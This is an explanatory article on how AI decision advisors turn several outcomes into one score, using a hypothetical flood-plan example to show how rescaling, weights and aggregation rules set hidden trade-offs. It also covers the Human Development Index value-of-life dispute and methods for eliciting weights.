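# When AI advisors should report separate outcomes instead of a single score

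## What an AI advisor's single score is made of

An AI advisor is a computer system that helps a person or organisation make a choice. It may forecast how many people a flood would kill, or recommend one of several building plans. The options usually differ in more than one way. For example, one plan may save more lives while another spares more land. The advisor can combine the outcomes into an aggregate score, which is a single number, rank or verdict. Or it can give a separate report, which lists each outcome for each option in its own unit, such as deaths, households or hectares, without a total.

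Statisticians who build international indices faced the choice between a single score and separate outcomes before AI advisors did. Saisana's *20 lessons from 20 years*, a 2023 presentation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes a composite indicator, which combines many indicators into a single score, from a scoreboard, which keeps them side by side. Saisana reports that her audience is polarised over composite indicators. The enthusiasts come mostly from advocacy groups with their own index, while the sceptics are economists and official statisticians who worry that the choice of variables, weights and aggregation method is subjective. Decision analysts have a parallel tradition, multi-criteria decision analysis, for choosing between options when objectives conflict. AI advisors use techniques from both traditions, so the dispute over single scores applies to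 them too.

### What counts as an advisor

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treats a recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, as something that humans will evaluate. It becomes a decision once the system applies it automatically, which an AI advisor does not do. The term "AI advisor" is also broader in one way than the legal term "AI system". The Commission excludes software that only describes and displays data, and software that follows fixed human-written rules, so a dashboard that ranks places by a set formula may not be an AI system in law. It is still an AI advisor, because somebody acts on one number that stands for many.

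The most familiar single scores come from risk tools, such as the algorithms that help judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) gives this example alongside cancer diagnosis and hiring. If "reoffend" covers both shoplifting and assault, a single probability represents very different harms.

The National Risk Index is a ranking dashboard from FEMA, the US disaster agency. According to GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, the index gives each county a single score that combines expected yearly losses from 18 natural hazards with measures of how vulnerable residents are and how well the community could recover.

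An optimiser searches for the best option instead of scoring a given list. Costa, Vandervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Adaptation*, trained one to plan flood protection for central Copenhagen up to the year 2100. Each year, in each of 29 zones, it either picks a measure, such as a storage tank or porous paving, or does nothing. It looks for the sequence of choices with the lowest total cost.

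A language model can give its advice as a single verdict, such as "go to the emergency department" or "stay at home". Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that such a verdict combines an estimate of how likely an emergency is with a judgement, usually unstated, of how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone in needlessly.

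### Three flood plans

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, a city asks an AI advisor to compare three flood plans on three kinds of harm.

| | Deaths | Households forced to move | Hectares of wetland lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| Plan B | 14 | 900 | 50 |
| Plan C | 20 | 200 | 150 |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. No plan here dominates another. Plan A does best on deaths and households and worst on wetland. Plan B spares most of the wetland but displaces 900 households. Plan C has the most deaths, but it does better than A on wetland and better than B on households. If one plan had dominated the other two, the city could have chosen it from the table alone.

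Princeton Engineering describes flood strategies for Manhattan, developed with machine learning, that combine protecting some property with moving residents out of low-lying areas. The researchers reported the gain over a plain seawall as a single figure, a 5 to 15% lower cost.

### From outcomes to a score

Someone has to choose which outcomes go into the score, and any outcome left out has, in effect, a weight of zero. The city's list leaves out money, injuries and whether the displaced households are poor. The Copenhagen optimiser counts road damage, travel delays, cancelled trips, and the costs of building and maintaining the defences, but not deaths or injuries. Leaving those out is reasonable for a study of transport but would be odd for a city's whole flood policy.

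The predictions come next. In Copenhagen, a chain of models uses rainfall scenarios to predict water depths, then uses those depths to predict damaged roads and slow or impossible journeys. This is the most factual part of the process, and the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), which emphasizes British public-sector decisions, separates it from the rest. Subject-matter experts advise on how well each option performs and should express no preferences in that role. The preferences come from the "decision stakeholders", the people whose priorities the analysis is supposed to represent.

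Ten deaths and 400 hectares do not add up to anything as they stand. Rescaling (also called normalisation) converts them to a common scale. In the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*, the commonly adopted method is min-max: subtract the lowest value and divide by the range. For harms, this puts the best plan at 0 and the worst at 1:

r = (plan's harm − lowest harm) / (highest harm − lowest harm)

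Plan B's 14 deaths become (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4. Plan C's 200 households become (200 − 100) / (900 − 100) = 0.125, and its 150 hectares become (150 − 50) / (400 − 50) = 0.286. A 0 means only that a plan has the lowest figure of the three, so Plan A gets a 0 for deaths even though ten people die under it.

Money can serve as the common scale instead. Costa and colleagues convert delays into kroner using the official Danish value of travel time. They price a cancelled trip at 80% of its normal cost, a figure they chose from the range of 50 to 100% in the literature. An older version of FEMA's index also put a dollar value on human lives, counting each fatality, or ten injuries, as $11.6 million (*Expected Annual Loss*).

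A weight is the number each rescaled outcome is multiplied by before the outcomes are added together. Setting all the weights equal is also a choice. When FEMA asked for public comments on its index, some commenters objected to weighting the social vulnerability variables equally, because doing so might fail to identify the communities most at risk. FEMA officials told GAO that the structure of the calculation already accounts for the relative influence of the index's components. They did not explain why they had not tested that structure.

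The usual way to combine the outcomes is a weighted sum:

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

S is the harm score of one plan, and lower is better. The three r's are that plan's rescaled deaths, households and wetland. The three w's are the weights on those harms, which are each between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For any number of outcomes, analysts write the sum as S = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where i numbers the outcomes and Σ means "add them up". The Government Analysis Function uses the same formula but measures value instead of harm, so a higher overall value V is better. V typically runs from 0 to 100.

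With a weight of one third on each harm, the arithmetic is short:

- Plan A: (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.333
- Plan B: (0.4 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.467
- Plan C: (1 + 0.125 + 0.286) / 3 = 0.470

The advisor recommends Plan A even though it destroys eight times as much wetland as Plan B, because a weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a gain on one outcome can make up for any loss on another. The sum also assumes that the trade-off between two harms stays the same whatever the level of the third. The formula therefore cannot represent the preferences of a resident who would give up wetland to save homes, but only while deaths stay low. According to the Government Analysis Function, the practical sign of this problem is a stakeholder who keeps answering "it depends". The weights and ranges together also set exchange rates that the formula does not show, such as how many hectares of wetland count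 as much as one death.

Ranking discards even more information because it hides the size of the gaps between scores. A ranks first, B second and C third, but A leads B by 0.133 while B leads C by less than 0.004. Saisana quotes the economist Ravallion, who wrote in 2018 that he saw huge uncertainty in the middle 80% of the country rankings in the World Bank's Doing Business index and thought only the top and bottom looked reliable.

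The last step is the display. The mayor may see the words "Plan A", the number 0.333, or a stacked bar with one segment for each harm's contribution to the total. She can learn nothing about the score from the words "Plan A", but the stacked bar at least shows her that the whole score comes from wetland.

A language model can do all these steps by itself. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the analytic hierarchy process, which derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria. Its prompts instruct a model to identify three to five criteria, weight them, score the alternatives, calculate the totals and select the best alternative, so no human supplies a weight. These prompts at least require the model to write down the weights, whereas a model that is simply asked for advice may not write down any of the steps.

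### Four grounds for contesting a total

A councillor who objects to the score of 0.333 may think that the predictions are uncertain, that people disagree, that the weights are unknown, or that no weights are right. The score looks the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Yamin and colleagues similarly argue that a triage model that cannot recognise an emergency needs better diagnostic ability, while one that poorly weighs the two kinds of error needs explicit priorities.

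The most familiar problem is that predictions are uncertain. If Plan C displaced 190 households instead of 200, its score would fall to 0.466 and it would overtake Plan B, and no forecast of a flood plan is accurate to ten households. The input data can also change. FEMA changed its source for social vulnerability in 2025, which gave more than half of US counties a different value on that component. According to GAO, the agency did not determine how the change affected the composite scores. FEMA's parent department replied that it had run a sensitivity analysis, but GAO did not accept that the comparison qualified as one. Better data and models reduce this uncertainty, and a range around the score can show what remains.

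People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about which plan is best, because they weight the outcomes differently. A conservation group that puts a weight of 0.6 on wetland and 0.2 on each of the other harms gets 0.600 for Plan A, 0.280 for B and 0.396 for C, so it prefers Plan B, which has the lowest score. Further research on flood deaths gives it little reason to change those weights. In triage, Yamin and colleagues expect reasonable differences between a crowded urban emergency department, a remote clinic, a public-health payer and an anxious parent at midnight. Such differences can change much of the advice. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) presents a model that recommends AI policies by harm mitigation, cost and a participatory component. Different weights on the three led to largely different sets of policies, although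 some policies came up consistently. When people in a city disagree about the weights, the city needs a vote, a negotiation or somebody with the authority to decide.

The weights can also be unknown when nobody disagrees. A mayor may have settled priorities but never have put numbers on them, so the advisor has to guess, and a modest error can change which option wins. The British government's supplement to its Green Book on appraisal, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, has a worked example with four criteria. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15%, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10%, C beats A by 83 to 82.5. The ranking of the flood plans is just as sensitive. A weight of 0.1 on deaths and 0.45 on each of the other harms puts Plan C first, so each of the three plans wins under some set of weights. Careful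 questioning of the mayor can narrow the range of weights, but it helps less if the mayor can't see or change the weights the advisor uses. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that organisations that buy commercial AI for decision support take on the vendor's built-in value judgements, which they can neither see nor renegotiate.

All that questioning assumes there is an answer to find. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives the example of a person who must choose between two groups, one of a thousand people and one that contains her mother. Her own priorities, numbers and family, conflict, and she may be unable to reach a decision that she regards as morally authoritative. Kozlovski, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, holds that in some choices neither option is better and the two are not equally good, so the chooser has to commit to one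 without a right answer to discover. Whether such incommensurable options exist is disputed. If the three flood plans are such a case, there is no correct set of weights for the advisor to use, even if the city perfects its forecasts, holds its vote and interviews the mayor at length.

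## How rescaling and the formula set the price of each harm

When the advisor gave the three flood harms equal weights, it also set how many displaced households or hectares of wetland counted as much as one human life, and nobody at city hall had chosen those numbers.

### How many households equal one death

Deaths run from 10 to 20 across the three plans, a range of 10, so one extra death adds 1/10 to a plan's rescaled deaths. Displaced households run from 100 to 900, so one extra household adds only 1/800. With equal weights, 80 extra households therefore raise the score exactly as much as one extra death. Wetland loss has a range of 350 hectares, which makes one death equal to 35 hectares. The general formula for the exchange rate between harm i and harm j is:

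units of j that equal one unit of i = (wᵢ / Rᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ / Rⱼ)

Here w is a harm's weight and R is its range. The conservation group gave wetland three times the weight of deaths, which in effect equated one death with about 12 hectares of wetland, though its members may never have thought of their weights that way.

How much each harm counts against the others also depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose a consultant adds Plan D, with 22 deaths, 300 displaced households and 200 hectares of lost wetland. Plan C does better on all three harms, so the city has no reason to choose D. But D has more deaths than any other plan, so adding it increases the range for deaths from 10 to 12. One death now counts as much as about 67 displaced households (800/12) or about 29 hectares of lost wetland (350/12).

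| | Score without Plan D | Score with Plan D |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Plan B | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| Plan C | 0.470 | 0.415 |
| Plan D | – | 0.560 |

Adding Plan D reverses the order of Plans B and C, although their figures and the weights are unchanged. Compared with B, Plan C causes six more deaths and loses 100 more hectares but displaces 700 fewer households. Without D, the six deaths count as much as displacing 480 households, and the 100 hectares count as much as displacing about 229. The total of 709 is slightly more than 700, so B ranks above C. With D, the six deaths count as only 400 households, which lowers the total to 629 and puts C above B.

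Plan A still comes first, so the swap doesn't change the decision. But if Plan A turned out to be impossible to build, the choice between B and C would depend on whether someone had listed D, a plan nobody wants. A consultant who preferred C could add D on purpose.

The city could keep the old trade-offs between harms by adjusting the weights whenever a range changes. Here, the weight on deaths would have to rise to 0.375 and the other two would have to fall to 0.3125. Or the city could fix the bounds in advance, for example at 0 to 30 deaths, 0 to 1,000 households and 0 to 500 hectares. Adding Plan D would then not change the other plans' scores, but the bounds would still set the trade-offs. With equal weights, these bounds make one death equal to about 33 households or 17 hectares. Plan C now comes first, with a harm score of 0.389 against 0.411 for A and 0.489 for B. An analyst who chose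 these bounds because they are round numbers would unintentionally decide which plan ranks first.

### Why a weight in a sum does not measure importance

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which one variable trades off against another. Munda and Nardo (2005) argue in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that it is therefore always wrong to read these weights as measures of importance, as most people do. In their proof, a country's score on variable j falls by one unit, which lowers the total by wⱼ. Each one-unit rise in variable r adds wᵣ, so r must rise by wⱼ/wᵣ units to restore the total, whatever the country's other scores.

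A trade-off rate changes with the units of measurement, even when the importance of each outcome stays the same. Munda and Nardo imagine a sustainability index in which one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP. With GDP in euros, the weight on species has to be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If the analysts switch to GDP per head in a country of a million people, the same trade-off becomes one point for 100 euros. The weight on species then has to be only 100 times the weight on GDP, although the analysts value species as much as before.

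Even after rescaling, the weights must be chosen to match the intended trade-off between outcomes. In Munda and Nardo's example, 100 million euros of GDP is traded off against 100 euros of GDP per head. If analysts divide every figure by that of the leading country, the first amount becomes 0.1% of the largest GDP and the second becomes about 0.3% of the highest GDP per head. To preserve the trade-off, the weight on GDP must be about three times the weight on GDP per head.

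If a councillor tells the advisor that deaths are "twice as important" as homes, the advisor can't use that in a sum because it is ambiguous. She might mean that one death is as bad as two households losing their homes, or that the gap of 10 deaths between the best and worst plans matters twice as much as the gap of 800 households, which would make one death as bad as 160 households losing their homes. Munda and Nardo accept weights for a sum only if they come from asking people directly what they would trade for what, and admit that this is much harder work.

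### Stated weights and actual influence

People who read weights as importance may also expect a variable with a large weight to have a large influence on the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, tested whether it does. Their measure of influence is the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

Sᵢ = V(E[y | xᵢ]) / V(y)

Here y is the index, xᵢ is one of its variables, V is the variance and E[y | xᵢ] is the average index value among countries with a given value of xᵢ. The ratio is the share of the variation in the index that would disappear, on average, if xᵢ were the same in every country. When the relationship between xᵢ and the index is linear, the ratio equals their squared correlation.

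Paruolo and colleagues describe a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with equal weights. If publications vary much more between people than the other two (a variance of 7 against 1), their influence is 0.78, while teaching and administration have 0.016 each. The dean can standardise the three variables so that they vary equally. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 0.66 and publications have only 0.23. A researcher could fairly complain that publications now count for much less than teaching, despite the equal weights.

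The team then examined six real indices. For each variable, they divided its weight by the largest weight in the index, and its influence by the influence of the variable with the largest weight. They reported the biggest gap between these two ratios, so a gap of 0 means that influence matches the stated weights.

| Index | Biggest gap |
|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2010 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | 0.34 |
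| Academic Ranking of World Universities, 2008 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education Supplement university ranking, 2008 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | 0.63 |
| Sustainable Society Index | 0.91 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and GDP per head had 33%, a ratio of 0.33. Their influences were 0.81 and 0.84, a ratio of 0.96, so the two ratios differ by 0.63. All four variables in that index rose and fell together so closely that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, some components instead move in opposite directions. Two of them, sustainable use of resources and "sustainable world", each have a weight of two sevenths. Holding the first constant would remove about two thirds of the variation in the index, while holding the second constant would remove less than a tenth.

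Different weights would not usually fix this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated, for five of the six indices, which weights would produce the stated importance. For four of those indices, some weights would have to be negative, so a country would lose points for doing well on something the index is meant to reward.

A variable can get a high correlation ratio just by moving with the others. Enrolment had an influence of 0.81 partly because countries with high enrolment also tend to be rich, literate and long-lived. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that a country could use the measure to decide what to improve, which works only if improving one variable also improves the others. If a government raises enrolment and nothing else changes, the index rises by the small amount that the 11% weight allows. The measure also needs many cases, so it suits a dashboard that ranks thousands of counties better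 than a list of three flood plans.

### The price of a year of life

The 2010 Human Development Index did best in that test, yet its exchange rates caused a public dispute. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the index every year to rank countries by health, education and income. Until 2010 it took the ordinary average of the three. It then switched to the geometric mean, which multiplies the three components and takes the cube root:

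HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, a paper by two UNDP officials, list the bounds for rescaling. If L is life expectancy in years and Y is yearly national income per person in dollars, adjusted for differences in prices, then:

health = (L − 20) / (83.2 − 20)

income = (ln Y − ln 163) / (ln 108,211 − ln 163)

The natural logarithm, ln, makes an extra dollar count for less in a richer country.

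These formulas imply a price for a year of life, namely the extra income that would keep the index constant if life expectancy fell by a year. In a product, a small percentage fall in one component cancels an equal percentage rise in another. Losing one year lowers the health component by a fraction 1/(L − 20). Gaining one dollar raises the income component by a fraction 1/(Y × ln(Y/163)). Dividing the first by the second gives the price:

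value of one year = Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

Education and both upper bounds cancel out. Zimbabwe had a life expectancy of 47 years and an income of about $176 per person, so the formula gives 176 × ln(176/163) / 27, or about 50 cents.

Martin Ravallion, then head of research on development at the World Bank, did this calculation for every country in the index. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, he reports that the implied value of an extra year of life ranged from $0.51 in Zimbabwe to $8,800 in Qatar. As Ravallion (2011) explains in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, if Zimbabwe adopted a policy that raised yearly income by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year, its index score would rise. The value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while income was 460 times higher. By contrast, Ravallion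 (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return.

Ravallion traces the low values for longevity mainly to the geometric mean. Under an ordinary average with the same bounds, a year of life would be worth about 10% of income in every country, or about $18 in Zimbabwe. Under the geometric mean, the value of a year depends on how far a country's income is above the lower bound. Zimbabwe's income (Y) was only about $13 above the $163 bound, so ln(Y/163) was close to zero, and so was the value of a year. A lower bound of $100 would have raised that value to about $3.70.

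In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Ravallion asks how the country could catch up with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which was second from the bottom. Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years to do so through health alone. An income of $240 per person would also be enough. UNDP had created the index to draw attention away from economic growth, but growth was Zimbabwe's only realistic way to raise its ranking.

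Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the report, defended the new formula in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argues that if an HIV epidemic devastates a country's health, the country should care more about health than it did before, but an ordinary average counts an extra year of life the same at any level of health. He also rejects Ravallion's reading of the numbers. In his view, the index measures capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to lead the lives they choose, not welfare, so the 17,000-fold gap shows only that extra income does very little for capabilities in rich countries.

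Ravallion replied that a trade-off is just the ratio of two marginal weights, so there is nothing incorrect about calculating it. He added that Rodríguez could not dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant and also praise how the new formula handles substitution, because substitution is a matter of trade-offs.

Ravallion's argument is stronger. A minister who picks the policy with the higher index value gives up years of life at the index's rate, whether the index measures welfare or capabilities. Rodríguez's explanation also applies only to the rich end of the scale, while the 51 cents comes from the $163 lower bound for income. Klugman and Kovacevic describe the lower bounds as subsistence levels and argue that people close to one of them can make little use of gains elsewhere. For example, schooling does little for someone who is starving. That is a good reason for a year of life to have a lower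 price in very poor countries, but it doesn't justify a price of 51 cents.

Ravallion recommended an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which generalises the old average and also allows imperfect substitution, but it was not necessarily better overall. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but finds that the Human Development Index gives more sensible rankings. So judging a formula requires checking both its trade-offs and its rankings. Zambrano proposes dropping the assumptions that cause the problems with each and asking the public what the trade-offs should be. Fleurbaey (2019), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends the principle behind the geometric mean, arguing that some complementarity between income, health and education reflects the importance of balanced development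 and need not lower the priority of lives in poor countries.

UNDP has kept the geometric mean. According to its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the lower bound for income is now $100. For Benin, with a life expectancy of 60.8 years and an income of $3,806, the same calculation makes a year of life worth about $340, or 9% of income. UNDP also ignores income above $75,000 per person. Nine countries, including Norway and Qatar, exceeded that level in 2023, so extra income there cannot offset any loss of life expectancy.

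### Other ways to combine the harms

The city could also use the geometric mean for its flood plans. The formula needs scores in which higher is better, so the advisor would first subtract each rescaled harm from 1. If the bounds come from the list of plans, each of the three plans gets a 0 on the harm where it is the worst. Multiplying by that 0 makes each plan's overall score 0, so the score can't rank them. Adding the pointless Plan D then makes C win with 0.471, because D replaces C as the worst plan on deaths while A and B stay at 0.

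The fixed bounds of 30 deaths, 1,000 households and 500 hectares avoid the tie. Plan C gets 0.571, A gets 0.493 and B gets 0.363. C's lead over A is larger than under the weighted sum because the geometric mean penalises lopsided plans, and A destroys 400 of a possible 500 hectares. One death now counts as much as 5 hectares at Plan A, where wetland loss is close to its bound, and as much as 35 hectares at Plan C. The value choices here are how much to penalise an uneven result and where to put the zero. Klugman and Kovacevic point out that multiplying a component by a constant leaves a geometric-mean ranking unchanged, but moving the minimum can change it.

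Both rules are compensatory, meaning that a gain on one component can make up for a loss on another, although the geometric mean makes this harder as one component approaches zero. Munda and Nardo object that a weighted sum lets economic growth make up for any amount of environmental destruction. Non-compensatory rules restrict these trade-offs.

A veto limit rules out any plan that exceeds a set level of one harm. A limit of 500 displaced households rules out Plan B, even though B destroys the least wetland. Choosing the limit is a value judgment. This one would reject a plan that displaced 501 households and killed nobody but accept one that displaced 499 and killed 20. Several limits together can also rule out every plan, as the city would find if it allowed at most 500 displaced households, 15 deaths and 300 hectares of destroyed wetland.

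The limit that rules out Plan B does not choose between Plans A and C. If the city goes back to the weighted sum to compare them, it has to check the ranges again. Without Plan B, the number of displaced households ranges only from 100 to 200, so one death counts as much as 10 displaced households instead of 80. Plan A still wins, but a limit meant to protect households has made each displaced household count eight times as much relative to a death.

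Strict priority, which theorists call a lexicographic rule, ranks the harms and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. Plan A wins if deaths rank first, and Plan B wins if wetland does. The value choice is the ranking, which means that no reduction in a lower-ranked harm can justify any increase in a higher-ranked one. With deaths first, a plan with 9 deaths and 50,000 displaced households would beat Plan A, which has 10 deaths and 100 displaced households. Flood forecasts are not accurate to one death, so following the rule could displace a whole town over a difference that may not exist. The rule also makes the lower-ranked harms nearly irrelevant, since exact ties are rare.

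Pairwise voting treats each harm as a voter. The advisor compares the plans two at a time, and the plan that does better on more harms wins. Plan A beats both B and C on deaths and households, so it wins both its comparisons. Plan B beats C on deaths and wetland. Adding Plan D changes none of these results.

Voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose engineers improve Plan C so that it displaces 90 households instead of 200:

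- A beats B, with fewer deaths and fewer displaced households.
- B beats C, with fewer deaths and less wetland lost.
- C beats A, with fewer displaced households and less wetland lost.

Whichever plan the city picks, another beats it by two harms to one. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered such cycles in elections, and they can occur even though the ranking on each harm is consistent. The advisor needs a further rule to break the cycle. It could give the harms unequal votes, say 0.40 for deaths, 0.35 for households and 0.25 for wetland. A then beats B by 0.75 to 0.25, B beats C by 0.65 to 0.35, and C beats A by 0.60 to 0.40. If the advisor disregards the narrowest majority, C's over A, then A comes first.

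In a vote of this kind, the weights can express importance because the rule never adds deaths to hectares and so needs no exchange rate between them. Munda and Nardo therefore hold that anyone who wants to use weights as importance must use a rule that picks the plan that beats every other, whenever there is one. *Aggregating the Human Development Index* applies this approach to UNDP's whole index to minimize compensation between its dimensions.

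Munda and Nardo acknowledge that the rule may discard information about how strong a preference is. On households, the improved Plan C beats A by 10 and A beats B by 800, but each lead counts for the same 0.35 of the vote. Ignoring the size of a harm is also a value choice, and residents of the 800 homes might well object to it.

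## Where the weights come from and why methods disagree

Someone has to supply the weights, whether the city adds up each plan's harms or counts the harms on which each plan does better, with some harms counting more than others. Multi-criteria decision analysis has several procedures for getting weights from people. Different procedures can give the same mayor different weights, and sometimes lead to a different plan.

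### How analysts ask for weights

Direct rating is the simplest procedure. The analyst asks the mayor to divide 100 points among the harms, and she gives 50 to deaths and 25 each to households and wetland. Saying that deaths "count for half" or are "twice as important" has no fixed meaning until someone states the range of deaths. Her weights make one death as bad as 160 displaced households over the plans' range of 10 deaths, but would make it as bad as 1,600 over a range of one death.

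In swing weighting, the mayor compares improvements over each harm's full range, from its worst level to its best. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes the steps. The mayor imagines a plan with the worst figure on every harm, with 20 deaths, 900 displaced households and 400 hectares of lost wetland. She picks the harm she would most like to move to its best level and gives that improvement 100 points. Suppose she picks cutting displaced households from 900 to 100, then gives 80 points to cutting deaths from 20 to 10 and 40 to saving 350 hectares of wetland. Dividing by the total of 220 gives weights of about 0.45 for households, 0.36 for deaths and 0.18 for wetland. Households have the largest weight, but one death still counts as much as 64 displaced households.

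In the trade-off method, the mayor compares two imaginary plans that differ on only two harms and adjusts one figure until the plans seem equally bad. For example, she might decide that 10 deaths and 900 displaced households are as bad as 20 deaths and 260 displaced households. That judgment also makes one death as bad as 64 displaced households, but this time she has stated the trade-off herself.

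The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, uses pairwise comparison. The mayor says which of two harms is more important and by how much, from 1 for "equally" to 9 for "extremely more". Suppose she gives these answers:

| | Deaths | Households | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Households | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Wetland | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

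Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If deaths are 3 times as important as households, and households twice as important as wetland, then deaths should be 6 times as important as wetland, but she said 5. Analysts usually reconcile the answers by calculating the table's principal eigenvector. With three harms, this amounts to multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product and dividing each root by the sum of all three. The weights are 0.65 for deaths, 0.23 for households and 0.12 for wetland.

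An analyst can also ask only for a ranking of the criteria and use a formula to turn it into weights. *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2017) compares several such formulas. With three criteria, the top one gets a weight of 0.50, 0.55 or 0.61, depending on the formula. In simulated choices among three options on three criteria, ranking-based formulas found the best option 87 to 90% of the time, compared with 73 to 78% for equal weights. A ranking is therefore well worth asking for, but it may not settle a close choice. If a tenants' association ranks the gap in households first, wetland second and deaths third, Plan C scores highest under the formulas that give 0.50 and 0.61, but Plan A does under the one that gives 0.55.

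### How the question changes the answer

A weighted sum requires people to lower an attribute's weight when its range shrinks. Experimenters have tested whether people do this by asking them to weight the same attributes over wider and narrower ranges. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects the results, several of which are measured on an index that is 1 if people adjust fully and 0 if they do not adjust at all. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found an average of 0.34. The weighting method makes a large difference. In the experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995), direct rating scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62 and the trade-off method between 0.63 and 0.78.

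People may have a sensible reason for keeping their weights when the list of options changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants. They suggested that the students already had plausible ranges in mind and saw no reason to change their weights. Such weights express general priorities, but they give the wrong answer in a formula that rescales each attribute to the options on the list.

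In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling stretches that $200 difference across the whole price scale, so the cheapest car wins, although it has the worst mileage and style and neither of the others performs worse. Fully adjusting the weights to the ranges would cut the weight on price to 0.18, and the most expensive car would win easily. With the weights that Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the level swing weighting reached in Fischer's experiments, the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 points to 4.94. Swing weighting is therefore better than direct rating but does not remove the problem. Monat proposes keeping the importance weights and fixing the ends of each scale in advance, based on the buyer's wider experience.

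How finely a list of harms is divided can also change the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives split into three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives split in more detail received significantly more weight. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) suggests this happens because people start from equal weights and adjust them too little.

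Suppose the flood dashboard lists wetland twice, as "bird habitat" and "natural flood storage", and both rows count the same lost hectares. If the mayor leaves the four rows at equal weights, wetland now has half the total weight instead of a third, and Plan B replaces Plan A as the winner. Whoever designs the dashboard can cause this switch without editing a forecast or a weight.

The evidence for the splitting effect is weaker for individuals than for groups. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, note that averages across many people tend towards even weights, so an average can show an effect that no individual shows. This matters less for a public body that already averages its respondents' weights.

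Weighting methods give different results even with the same ranges and the same list. In a 1997 experiment by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 407 people, mostly students, each used five weighting methods to compare three jobs of their own choosing on two to five criteria. For 69% of them, the same job came first under all five methods. For the other 31%, the choice of method could change the recommendation.

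Pairwise comparison produced the most extreme weights. On the usual 1-to-9 scale, people's most important criterion got almost four times the weight of the next one, compared with about 1.2 to 1.6 times under direct rating, swing weighting and the trade-off method. Some participants used a different scale, on which "strongly more important" meant 2.33 instead of 5. They chose each verbal label about as often as the others did, which suggests they paid little attention to the numbers. If the mayor gave the same verbal answers on that scale, her weight on deaths would be 0.48 instead of 0.65.

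Participants also favored round numbers, with 62% using only multiples of ten in swing weighting. They were about equally satisfied with the scores from every method, so asking the mayor whether a result "feels right" is unlikely to reveal which weights reflect her priorities. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen recommend using more than one method to expose inconsistencies.

### When a copied plan changes the winner

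Analysts can use pairwise comparison to score the plans as well as to weight the harms. In the original version, the plans' scores on each harm add up to 1, and plans that do better on that harm get higher scores. Suppose the mayor bases these scores on the ratios of the figures, so a plan that destroys half as much wetland gets twice the score for wetland. The harms have equal weights and, in this method, a higher score is better. Then a consultant submits Plan A a second time under another name.

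| | Without the copy | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.386 | 0.258 |
| Copy of Plan A | – | 0.258 |
| Plan B | 0.359 | 0.299 |
| Plan C | 0.255 | 0.186 |

Plan B now wins, although no plan has changed. Plan A and its copy split the points for deaths and households, where A is strong. Plan B gets most of its points from wetland, where the copy takes few points.

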